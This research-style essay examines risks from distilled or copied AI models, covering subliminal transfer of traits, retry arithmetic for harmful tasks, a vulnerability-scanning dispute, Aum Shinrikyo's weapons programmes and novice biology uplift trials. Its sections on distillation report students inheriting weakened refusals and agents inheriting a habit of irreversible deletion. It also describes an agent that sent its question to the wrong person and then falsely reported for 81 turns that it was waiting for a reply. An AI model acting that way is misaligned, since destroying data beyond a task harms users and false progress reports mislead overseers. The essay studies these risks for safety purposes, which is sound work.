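Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also learn things the teacher's answers don't appear to contain, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything except numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. This student became more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

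The effect was reliable mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model. A short calculation shows why that might matter. Suppose both start with the parameters θ, and that acquiring the habit changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount δ. Let J record how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. Then, for any input:

teacher's output − student's output ≈ J δ

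If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step changes the student's parameters by:

step ≈ η Jᵀ J δ

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction, multiply the step by δ:

δ · step ≈ η |J δ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Training on number lists can therefore move it a little towards loving cats. The argument fails if the two models have different starting parameters, because the same change can then affect each one differently. The calculation covers only one small step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be after thousands.

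In practice the effect may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters instead. It also depended on the wording at the start of each conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when that wording matched its training, but in only 13% when the researchers left it out, compared with a normal rate of 9%.

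The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence supports. Some of Cloud and colleagues' most reliable results came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But the objection applies to much of the later research, which also used LoRA.

That includes an experiment on refusals by König and colleagues. They weakened the refusals of two teachers by different amounts, collected only harmless answers, and trained students that started as unmodified versions of the same models. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher gave unsafe responses to 92% of harmful prompts, up from 4%. Its student reached 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the intact teacher:

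share passed on = (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61

Llama 2 was less affected. Its student stayed at 5% when the teacher was at 45%, and reached 33% only when the teacher was at 97%. So someone who distils a model with its refusals removed may weaken the student's refusals too, and wouldn't see the problem by reading the training data.

Abilities can apparently pass this way as well. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn an arbitrary rule for turning four inputs into four outputs, and a student learned some of the rule from unrelated data. Learning such a rule is far simpler than learning to write exploits, but the result weakens the assumption that a student can learn only the skills its data demonstrates.

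### Agents that learned to delete

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether an agent could inherit a destructive habit. The researchers trained a Llama model on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something, such as a spam account. This teacher model then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or preparing reports. The researchers removed every plan that contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of the Llama model on the rest.

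The student was given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the item or do something reversible. It chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied widely across the student's three training runs, which gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

Part of the increase was unrelated to deletion and came from the teacher's short plans, which went straight to one action. A student that copied this style had less chance to look around first. Dang and colleagues measured this effect with a control student, whose teacher had learned from the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions. The control student chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time.

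In a more realistic test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their actions took effect. The student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model. The student usually obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion, but its default behavior had changed. An ordinary ability test would miss this change because the student had kept most of its general ability.

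The habit still came across after a second AI model reviewed 1,200 plans that had passed the word filter and found one to remove. The word filter had discarded between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, depending on the run, so the mix of tasks that remained may have helped pass on the habit. The researchers couldn't establish how the student picked it up.

Transfer was weaker between model families. When a Qwen model learned from the Llama teacher, its average rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, though it fell to 3.6% in one of the three runs. This matters for commercial copying because an outside company has its own base model and can't start from Claude's or GPT's parameters.

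### Can good habits pass the same way?

The calculation above applies equally to good and bad habits, and some good ones do seem to pass to the copy. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a Qwen model, one more willing to accept harm to people for a business goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same ordinary science and knowledge questions. Tang and Yen then trained smaller models, including models from other developers, on only the correct answers.

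The students then faced workplace scenarios in which reaching the goal would put people at risk. IBM's Granite model avoided the harm 52% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher, 45% after the unmodified teacher and 28% after the harm-accepting one. A smaller Qwen model followed the same order, at 59%, 46% and 31%. The effect was weaker and less consistent with teachers built from a Mistral model. So the teacher and student don't strictly need to share a base model, at least when the questions are broad. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites another study that reached the same conclusion.

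Much of the signal was in about 2% of the words and word fragments in the answers, at points where the two teachers would have chosen differently. Leaving these out of training shrank the gap between the students by 28% to 64%. Having another model reword the answers did not eliminate the gap.

A cautious habit can also spread too far. The cautious teacher's students became less willing to act when only property was at risk. Dang and colleagues saw something similar in their control student, which learned from a teacher that preferred reversible actions. On tasks that required deletion, the student chose a reversible action 83% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model. This may have been ordinary imitation, because the filter removed only destructive actions and left the reversible ones for the student to see.

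Refusals are harder to judge. Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between their students in how often the students complied with openly harmful requests. But the two teachers hardly differed either, so there was little difference for the students to inherit.

Refusals may pass to students less easily than general caution, because a model refuses only when a request seems harmful. Dang and colleagues trained one teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of the habit. However, that teacher had learned its habit less thoroughly, and *Beyond Owls* reports that hidden triggers can pass to students. A cleaner test would be to take a model that never refuses, train it on a careful teacher's harmless answers, and see whether it starts refusing.

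Developers can deliberately train a student to refuse instead of relying on accidental transfer. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes using a teacher that refuses nearly everything to make a student safer without making it refuse harmless requests. Attempts to repair safety after distillation have had mixed results. In Tang and Yen's experiments, one round of safety training raised a student's compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 60%. A different method lowered it to 4%, but the student still accepted more harm in the workplace scenarios than one with an unmodified teacher. *RealSafe-R1* was more successful with R1's 32B student, raising its refusals of unsafe prompts from 26.5% to 81% with little loss of general ability.

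## Which harmful tasks can an unreliable model still do?

A copy without refusals will attempt harmful tasks, but it may fail at most of them. How much protection that gives depends on the task. A model that usually fails may be good enough if the user can see at once that an attempt has failed and can try again for a few dollars. Much of hacking allows quick, cheap retries, at least while the attacker works in private. Biological weapons work allows very few retries, and even a model that is usually right may not be enough when an attempt takes months and the user can't tell good advice from bad.

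### A chain of 20 steps

Suppose a task has n steps and all of them must succeed. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and failures are independent (one failure makes another neither more nor less likely), then:

chance of completing the task = pⁿ

If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that is 95% reliable at each step has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing it. A copy that is 90% reliable at each step has a 12% chance, so it completes the task about a third as often. On this arithmetic alone, weaker copies would be fairly harmless on long tasks.

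Suppose the user can tell after each step whether it worked, and can repeat a failed step once. A step that works 90% of the time then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. All 20 steps succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

| Reliability of each step | 20 steps, no checking | 20 steps, one retry after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
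| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 80% | 1% | 44% |

A 90% model with checks therefore does as well as a 99% model without them, and the retries add only about two steps on average. If the user could check only the final result, they would have to repeat the whole chain after each failure. Reaching the same 82% chance of success would take about 13 runs, or 260 steps.

This calculation assumes that the check takes little time or money and is always right, that a second try is independent of the first, and that a failed step doesn't harm the person trying. Each assumption holds for some harmful tasks and fails for others.

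Real agents follow the formula only roughly, and it can predict too much success or too little. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model solved 22%. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist in early mistakes. The average for all ten models, however, fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the same calculation gives roughly 34%.

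Later steps in a task also seem harder to get right. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the share of correct steps in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. Larger open models were more reliable per step, though the correlation was weak (0.36). A smaller copy will usually be less reliable at each step, but it is hard to predict how much less from its size.

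### Checks that miss errors

A real check misses some errors and sometimes raises a false alarm. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for the reliability of a step that has an imperfect check:

p′ = p(1 − f·b) + (1 − p)·c·r

Here c is the chance that the check catches an error, and r is the chance that the system then fixes it. f is the chance of a false alarm on a correct step, and b is the chance that the needless "fix" breaks that step. With p = 0.9, a perfect check (c = 1, f = 0) and a retry that works 90% of the time, p′ is 0.99, as before. But if false alarms also ruin one correct step in ten, p′ falls to 0.90, the same as with no checking.

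Dastidar works for Leni, which sells an AI business analyst, and measured these numbers on Leni's own product. In a test of 400 spreadsheet tasks, the check caught about 20% of faulty results and the system repaired about 75% of those, which rescued six tasks. The check raised no harmful false alarms. These rates are for whole tasks. If they also held for single steps, a step that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed 91.5% of the time, and the 20-step chain would succeed 17% of the time, compared with 82%.

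The choice of checking model also mattered. Leni used a small model it had trained partly on Claude's answers. When the large model that had edited the spreadsheets checked its own work instead, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. The numbers are tiny and Dastidar calls the experiment preliminary, but it suggests that an attacker gains little by asking a weak copy whether its own answer is right.

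Agents can also overlook clear evidence of their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to get information from a colleague through an office chat. It renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs, and because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover. But *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake.

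Repeating a step doesn't help if the mistake is in the plan. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

An unreliable model therefore needs an outside check on its work. In hacking, the computer often provides one by showing whether a program crashed or a password worked.

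### Repeating the whole task

When a user can recognise success only at the end, they can still run the whole task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on the simulated company network. If each new attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten more attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 90% in twenty-two.

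*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested whether repeated attempts helped DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, repair real software. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it solved 56%, counting a problem as solved if any attempt worked. That was more than the 43% that the best system at the time solved with a single attempt.

The result also shows that real attempts are far from independent. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 82% of them and 250 practically all. Instead, 44% were still unsolved after 250 attempts. As with effective dangerous capability, the average doesn't show that the model almost never solves some problems, and retries don't help with those.

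When failures cluster in this way, retrying helps less, but a long chain of steps is more likely to succeed. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right and all its errors fall in one run out of ten. The other nine runs are perfect, so a 20-step chain succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 12% if the errors were independent.

Someone who has a model attempt a task many times also needs a way to pick out the successful attempt. In programming, an automatic test can do this. Where no such test existed, *Large Language Monkeys* found that extra attempts stopped helping after several hundred, whether the answer was chosen by majority vote or by another model's scores. Someone with 250 sets of instructions for a dangerous experiment, one of them correct, is little better off than someone with none if they can't tell which one is correct.

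### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a dispute over software flaws was largely about this problem of picking out the right answer. Within two days of Anthropic announcing Claude Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE replied that small, cheap models could already do much of the same analysis of flaws. AISLE has built its own flaw-finding system, which works with models from several developers, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

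In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, one of these pieces of code, explained its context, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. A subtler flaw was much harder for them. One model explained it fully and another partly, while a third labeled the code sound.

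A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired version of the code. Fort ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but they also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version, and only one model was right every time.

A model that wrongly reports flaws in two-thirds of sound code would be nearly useless for a search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code) and ten are flawed. Even if the model caught all ten, it would also produce 6,660 false reports. The rate is probably much lower on ordinary code, which looks less like flawed code than repaired code does. But even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false reports alongside the ten real ones.

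Critics also objected that Fort had done the hardest part by isolating the code. Fort had conceded much of this in the original article, which calls the results an upper bound on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search. But Fort argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search in the same way.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection by giving models whole files. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, used three leading commercial models and two that it describes as open-source. Each model had eight attempts to find each of two flaws, making 80 attempts in all. No attempt produced a complete answer. In three attempts, the model named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the problem. In 18 others, it mentioned the function only as a secondary finding. The models did much better when Semgrep gave them just the relevant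 function. For the simpler flaw, all three commercial models identified the problem in every attempt, though none met Semgrep's strictest standard.

Isolating the code made the task much easier, as the critics said. But the commercial models Semgrep tested on whole files also failed, so its results don't show that open models are far behind commercial ones. Semgrep didn't compare either group with Mythos Preview under the same conditions.

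For a second article, *System Over Model*, Fort stopped giving models isolated code and built a simple scanner. It has a cheap model write notes on each file, search it for flaws, and then review its own findings several times. Six models, given the whole file with the simpler flaw, found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm on the repaired file in only one of 18. The repeated reviews seem to have solved most of the false-alarm problem for that file. Fort reports no such test for the subtler flaw and says the models missed some other known flaws altogether.

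Fort also ran the scanner on the core of an operating system, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Several were real defects, and the system's maintainers had confirmed at least one by the time the article came out. All the experiments together cost under $100 in model fees, not counting the experts' time.

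An outside test supports both sides. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, a security researcher who sells a course on such methods, ran the scanner with two small open-weight models on about 50 files. The first run was a poor guide to what either model could do. Both missed the simpler flaw, but on repeated runs one model found it 17 times out of 17, and the other's finding passed the scanner's review 11 times out of 14.

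Repeated runs did not fix the false reports. One model's first run marked 30 findings as valid, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the flaw that the researcher, clearbluejar, was looking for. Adding a stage to check whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw cut the 30 to five, which a person could check by hand. clearbluejar already knew the right answer when designing that stage, so it may not work as well on unknown flaws.

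These tests suggest that weak models can produce useful lists of possible flaws at very low cost, and that most of the remaining work is sorting out which are real. An attacker can stop after finding one real flaw, while a defender who wants to repair everything has to go through the whole list.

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into an exploit, and Fort only asked models to describe how they would do this. Semgrep notes that a working exploit also proves that the flaw is real. A model that can write exploits can therefore check which of its suspected flaws are real, which otherwise takes an expert. In April, hardly any model could reliably write exploits for well-defended software, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's later results suggest that open models are gaining this ability, at least when someone points them to the flaw.

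### The price of an attempt

Weaker models are often much cheaper to run, so a user can make more attempts for the same money. UK AISI estimated that one 100-million-token attempt at its simulated company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A user could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

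A useful way to compare such models is by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. The UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* credits the idea to Irregular. Suppose one model costs $85 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, so each success costs about $142. A much weaker model that costs $1.19 per attempt and succeeds once in a hundred attempts costs $119 per success, which is slightly cheaper.

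V4-Pro may never succeed at attacking this network, which would make it useless for that task however little it costs. It got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model at hacking, and UK AISI reports no complete attack by it. On easier tasks, V4-Pro is much cheaper than a stronger model. For tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, UK AISI puts the cost at $0.28 per task with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus.

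Users can also spend the money on longer attempts. In tests on models released up to November 2025, AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of its tasks were solvable only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so a tester with a small budget can mistake a model that needs more tokens for one that lacks the skill. Even at the higher limit, an attempt cost around $10 on average. Beyond some point the cost per success rises again, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

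### When failure has consequences

The prices above assume that a failed attempt costs only money. That is true when an attacker practises on a private copy of some software, but a failed attack on a live network can alert its owner. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, each failure has a probability d of alerting the owner, and an alert ends the attack for good. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying:

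chance of eventual success = s / (s + (1 − s)·d)

If nobody is watching (d = 0), a model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts eventually gets in, and so does one that succeeds on 60%. If the owner notices half of all failures, the 10% model gets in 18% of the time and the 60% model 75% of the time. Good monitoring therefore protects much better against a weak copy than against a strong one. The test by UK AISI and CAISI had no such monitoring, so Kimi K3's success rate there is probably higher than it would be on a network with active defenders.

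An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they break into can avoid most of the penalty for using an unreliable model. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, trying once on each of 100 networks gives about ten successes, even if every owner who sees a failure shuts the attacker out. This assumes that the networks are all as poorly defended as the simulated one and that their owners don't warn each other. An attacker who needs to get into one particular hospital or power company can't spread their attempts this way. The same copy could therefore be a serious threat to organisations overall, even if it is only a minor threat to any single well-defended one.

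### Two weapons programmes in one cult

Chemistry and biology offer fewer chances to retry. Each attempt needs materials, equipment and time, and a person may not find out that a product is useless until they use it. From 1990 to 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both chemical and biological weapons, which few groups have done. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs both programmes from interviews and correspondence with former leaders.

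The chemical programme had many failures, and the cult never learned to spread its weapons with any precision, but it still killed people with the nerve agent sarin. Members used several other nerve agents in attempted assassinations, which *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) describes as consistently unsuccessful. In June 1994 they released sarin they had made in a neighbourhood of the city of Matsumoto where three judges hearing a lawsuit against the cult were living (Olson, *Aum Shinrikyo*, 1999). The wind shifted, and Fox News reports that the judges survived while eight people in a nearby apartment building died. The following March the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands more ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

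The cult's biological programme is not known to have killed anyone. The cult released what it believed to be botulinum toxin or anthrax at several places in and around Tokyo. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts. Six years after a 1993 anthrax release, Takahashi, Keim and colleagues surveyed doctors at 39 medical facilities near the site (*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, 2004). None remembered a case of anthrax or an unexplained serious illness that might have been anthrax. After so long, the survey could have missed a mild case, but it is unlikely to have missed an epidemic.

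Going by Bleek's account, the cult's biological attacks most plausibly failed because it never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. In that case every attempt had the same fault, and ten attempts were no more likely to succeed than one. If each attempt had instead had an independent 10% chance of working, ten would have had a 65% chance of at least one success.

The cult also released its supposed toxin despite evidence that it did not work. Bleek reports that mice showed no ill effects from it, and that a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned did not become sick. The AI agents that Wang and colleagues studied made much the same mistake when they continued with a plan after seeing evidence against it.

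Danzig attributed the difference between the programmes partly to the skills they required. According to CNAS, he said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The cult's chief biologist specialised in viruses and had little experience with bacteria. A language model mostly provides written instructions, so it is likely to help less in biology than in chemistry. Trials in which volunteers do laboratory work with a model's help can test this more directly.

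The difference is larger because biological weapons also take longer to make. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues estimated that chemists need weeks to make a weapon and biologists need months. A long project gives the police more chances to intervene, even by accident. In 1990, the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid.

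Retrying helps much less with such delays. Suppose an attempt takes two months and works one time in ten, and the police have a 5% chance each month of stopping the group. Ten attempts take 20 months, and the group has only a 36% chance of lasting that long. Its chance of succeeding within ten attempts is about 42%, compared with 65% if the police could not stop it. If all the attempts share a hidden fault that makes them fail, the chance is zero.

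One cult is weak evidence, and Bleek thinks a more competent group could avoid many of Aum's mistakes. An adviser who knew bacteria well might have spotted the main mistake. So a weaker copy could matter in biology if it helped a group find out why its attempts kept failing, even if its instructions were often wrong.

However, finding one fault would probably not have been enough. Bleek describes the failure as having more than enough causes, since the cult would probably have struggled with every later stage too. Suppose a project has five stages and a group has a 30% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing all five is 0.2%. Perfect help from a model with one stage would raise that to 0.8%, and perfect help with three stages would raise it to only 9%.

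## How much help to a person counts as dangerous?

One person could call a rise in the chance of success from 0.2% to 0.8% a large increase, and another could call it almost nothing. Researchers measure such help as uplift:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative

How much a copy helps someone depends as much on what they would otherwise use as on the copy itself. People who disagree about whether a copy is dangerous are often comparing it with different alternatives.

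### What to compare a copy with

Suppose that people attempting a certain crime succeed 1% of the time with no help, 4% with a search engine and 8% with an open-weight model that is already public. With a new copy, they succeed 9% of the time. The copy's uplift is 8 percentage points over no help, 5 over a search engine and 1 over the open-weight model.

Comparing the model with no help exaggerates the danger, because almost everyone has a search engine. The comparison with a search engine shows how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, and the comparison with the older open model shows how much this release adds. A critic who cites 5 points and a developer who cites 1 can both be right, because they are using different comparisons.

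Now suppose the original model, with its safeguards off, would give a criminal a 15% chance of success, far higher than the copy would. If those safeguards work, criminals can't get that help from the original, so the copy should be compared with the search engine or the older open model. A copy can therefore be much weaker than its original and still give criminals real uplift.

Studies often report the ratio of two success rates, but the difference between them is a better measure for counting harmful acts. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is tenfold but adds only one success in about 1,100 attempts. A rise from 50% to 60% adds one in every ten, though the ratio is only 1.2.

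### Whom the companies have in mind

Leading developers use uplift to define capability thresholds in their safety policies. The table lists the main thresholds for weapons and hacking from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models.

| Company | Danger | What the model could do | Who would get the help | Compared with |
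|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help someone make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated |
| Anthropic | New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Replace one of the world's few leading specialists | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 |
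| OpenAI ("High") | Known biological or chemical threats | Give meaningful help that enables someone to create one | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI ("High") | Hacking | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Nobody in particular | Existing limits on the scale of attacks |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Help enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | People or groups with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
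| Google | Hacking | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Nobody in particular | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI also has a higher level, "Critical". In biology, a model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete all the laboratory work for a threat without human involvement. In hacking, one way to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) puts earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for hacking. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then begun rewriting the framework,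 so the definitions may change.

The thresholds mainly cover disasters. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. In April 2026, Google added a lower level for weapons attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe, but it has no such level for hacking. A copy could therefore stay below every threshold in the table and still help many people commit fraud.

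The companies mostly assess biological risk by what a person could do with the model, but OpenAI assesses hacking risk by what the model could automate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work. A copy that made a skilled criminal three times as productive might not reach OpenAI's High threshold.

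The same commentary describes misuse as a fairly low-stakes problem for models hosted on the developer's servers, because the developer will probably notice small-scale misuse first and can then withdraw the model. This reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight copies, which nobody can withdraw.

Read literally, OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds also leave a gap, because they cover only novices who want a known weapon and experts who want a new one. A model that was too unreliable for a novice but useful to a trained microbiologist making a known weapon might not reach any of them. Aum Shinrikyo's work with bacteria failed even though the cult's chief biologist had professional training, in viruses. That counts against the reply the companies might make, that a trained microbiologist needs little help.

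Under OpenAI's framework, a version that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below High ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to think it is significantly more capable than the original. This is sensible for models below High, since distilled models rarely outperform their teachers by much. But the framework gives no guidance on how much weaker a copy of a High model must be before it stops counting as High. None of the three policies applies to a copy that another company makes.

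### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best way to measure uplift is to give one group of people a model, withhold it from a similar group, and compare how many in each succeed. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran such a trial in a working biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest public trial of its kind.

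The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI models blocked. Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The work consisted of five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

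The participants used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In that respect, the models were closer to open-weight copies than to the product ordinary customers use.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, but a difference of one person is too small to be meaningful. None of the separate tasks showed a statistically significant difference either.

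There were some signs that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 17 points and statistically significant, but the researchers compared several tasks, so one significant result is weak evidence.

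Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose to do after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI got further even when they didn't finish. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI completed the step than of people without it.

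The models' mistakes help explain why progress didn't lead to more finished work. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than people without it but were about as likely to order the right materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over time, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them.

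### Trials on paper and on a screen

AI seems to help people much more when the task ends with a written answer. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Expert graders gave an average score of about 25% to plans from people with only the internet and about 63%, or 2.5 times as high, to plans from people who also had Opus 4. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold.

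The 38-point difference measures the quality of plans, not the chance that anyone could carry them out, so it isn't uplift as defined above. Active Site tested models from about the same period and found little or no benefit by the end of the laboratory work. The participants and tasks differed, but the results most likely contrast because a good plan removes only some of the obstacles.

A study from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also found large gains on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only ordinary internet access, on short questions and programming tasks related to biology. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, and novices with AI often did about as well as experts or the models working alone.

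The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number appears to be a ratio of odds. Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure, so a 5% chance of success is odds of 5 to 95. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5, and the difference is about 12 percentage points.

The gain varied greatly between tasks. On one programming task, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without it. On a set of long-form virology questions, it was 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it, which the study treats as no real difference. The virology result matters because a real project probably resembles a long answer more than a short one.

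Evidence about individual hackers can be much thinner. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI hacking system on practice exercises. The student could explore many strategies quickly, but a study with one participant and no comparison group can't measure uplift. The lack of large trials matters less in hacking than in biology, because a model can do much of the hacking itself. When Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network from start to finish, its success rate was close to what an unskilled user would get with the model.

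All these studies concern individuals, while serious weapons projects usually involve groups. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends studying groups too. A group can divide the work, and one skilled member can catch the model's errors. Trials of people working alone may therefore understate how much a model would help a group, though a group with good experts also needs a model less.

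### What an older null result shows

Open-weight models have probably caught up with the models in all three biology studies. Yong and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5, an open model, had dual-use abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which both came out after Active Site's trial ended. The Scale AI and SecureBio study appeared in February 2026, and the best open models have since trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. But these comparisons come from tests of the models without human users, and nobody seems to have repeated the trials with an open model. An open model could match a closed model's test scores and still be worse at, for example, interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment, and six in ten of Active Site's AI users uploaded images.

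So Active Site's result now applies more to copies than to frontier models. A copy about as good as the leading models of mid-2025 probably won't turn many novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. That is useful to know because those models already did well on written biology tests, and from the tests alone we would have expected more danger.

The result doesn't rule out substantial uplift even from those models. Very few people in either group finished the core tasks, so the trial measured the effect only roughly. The 95% range for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.6. If AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not.

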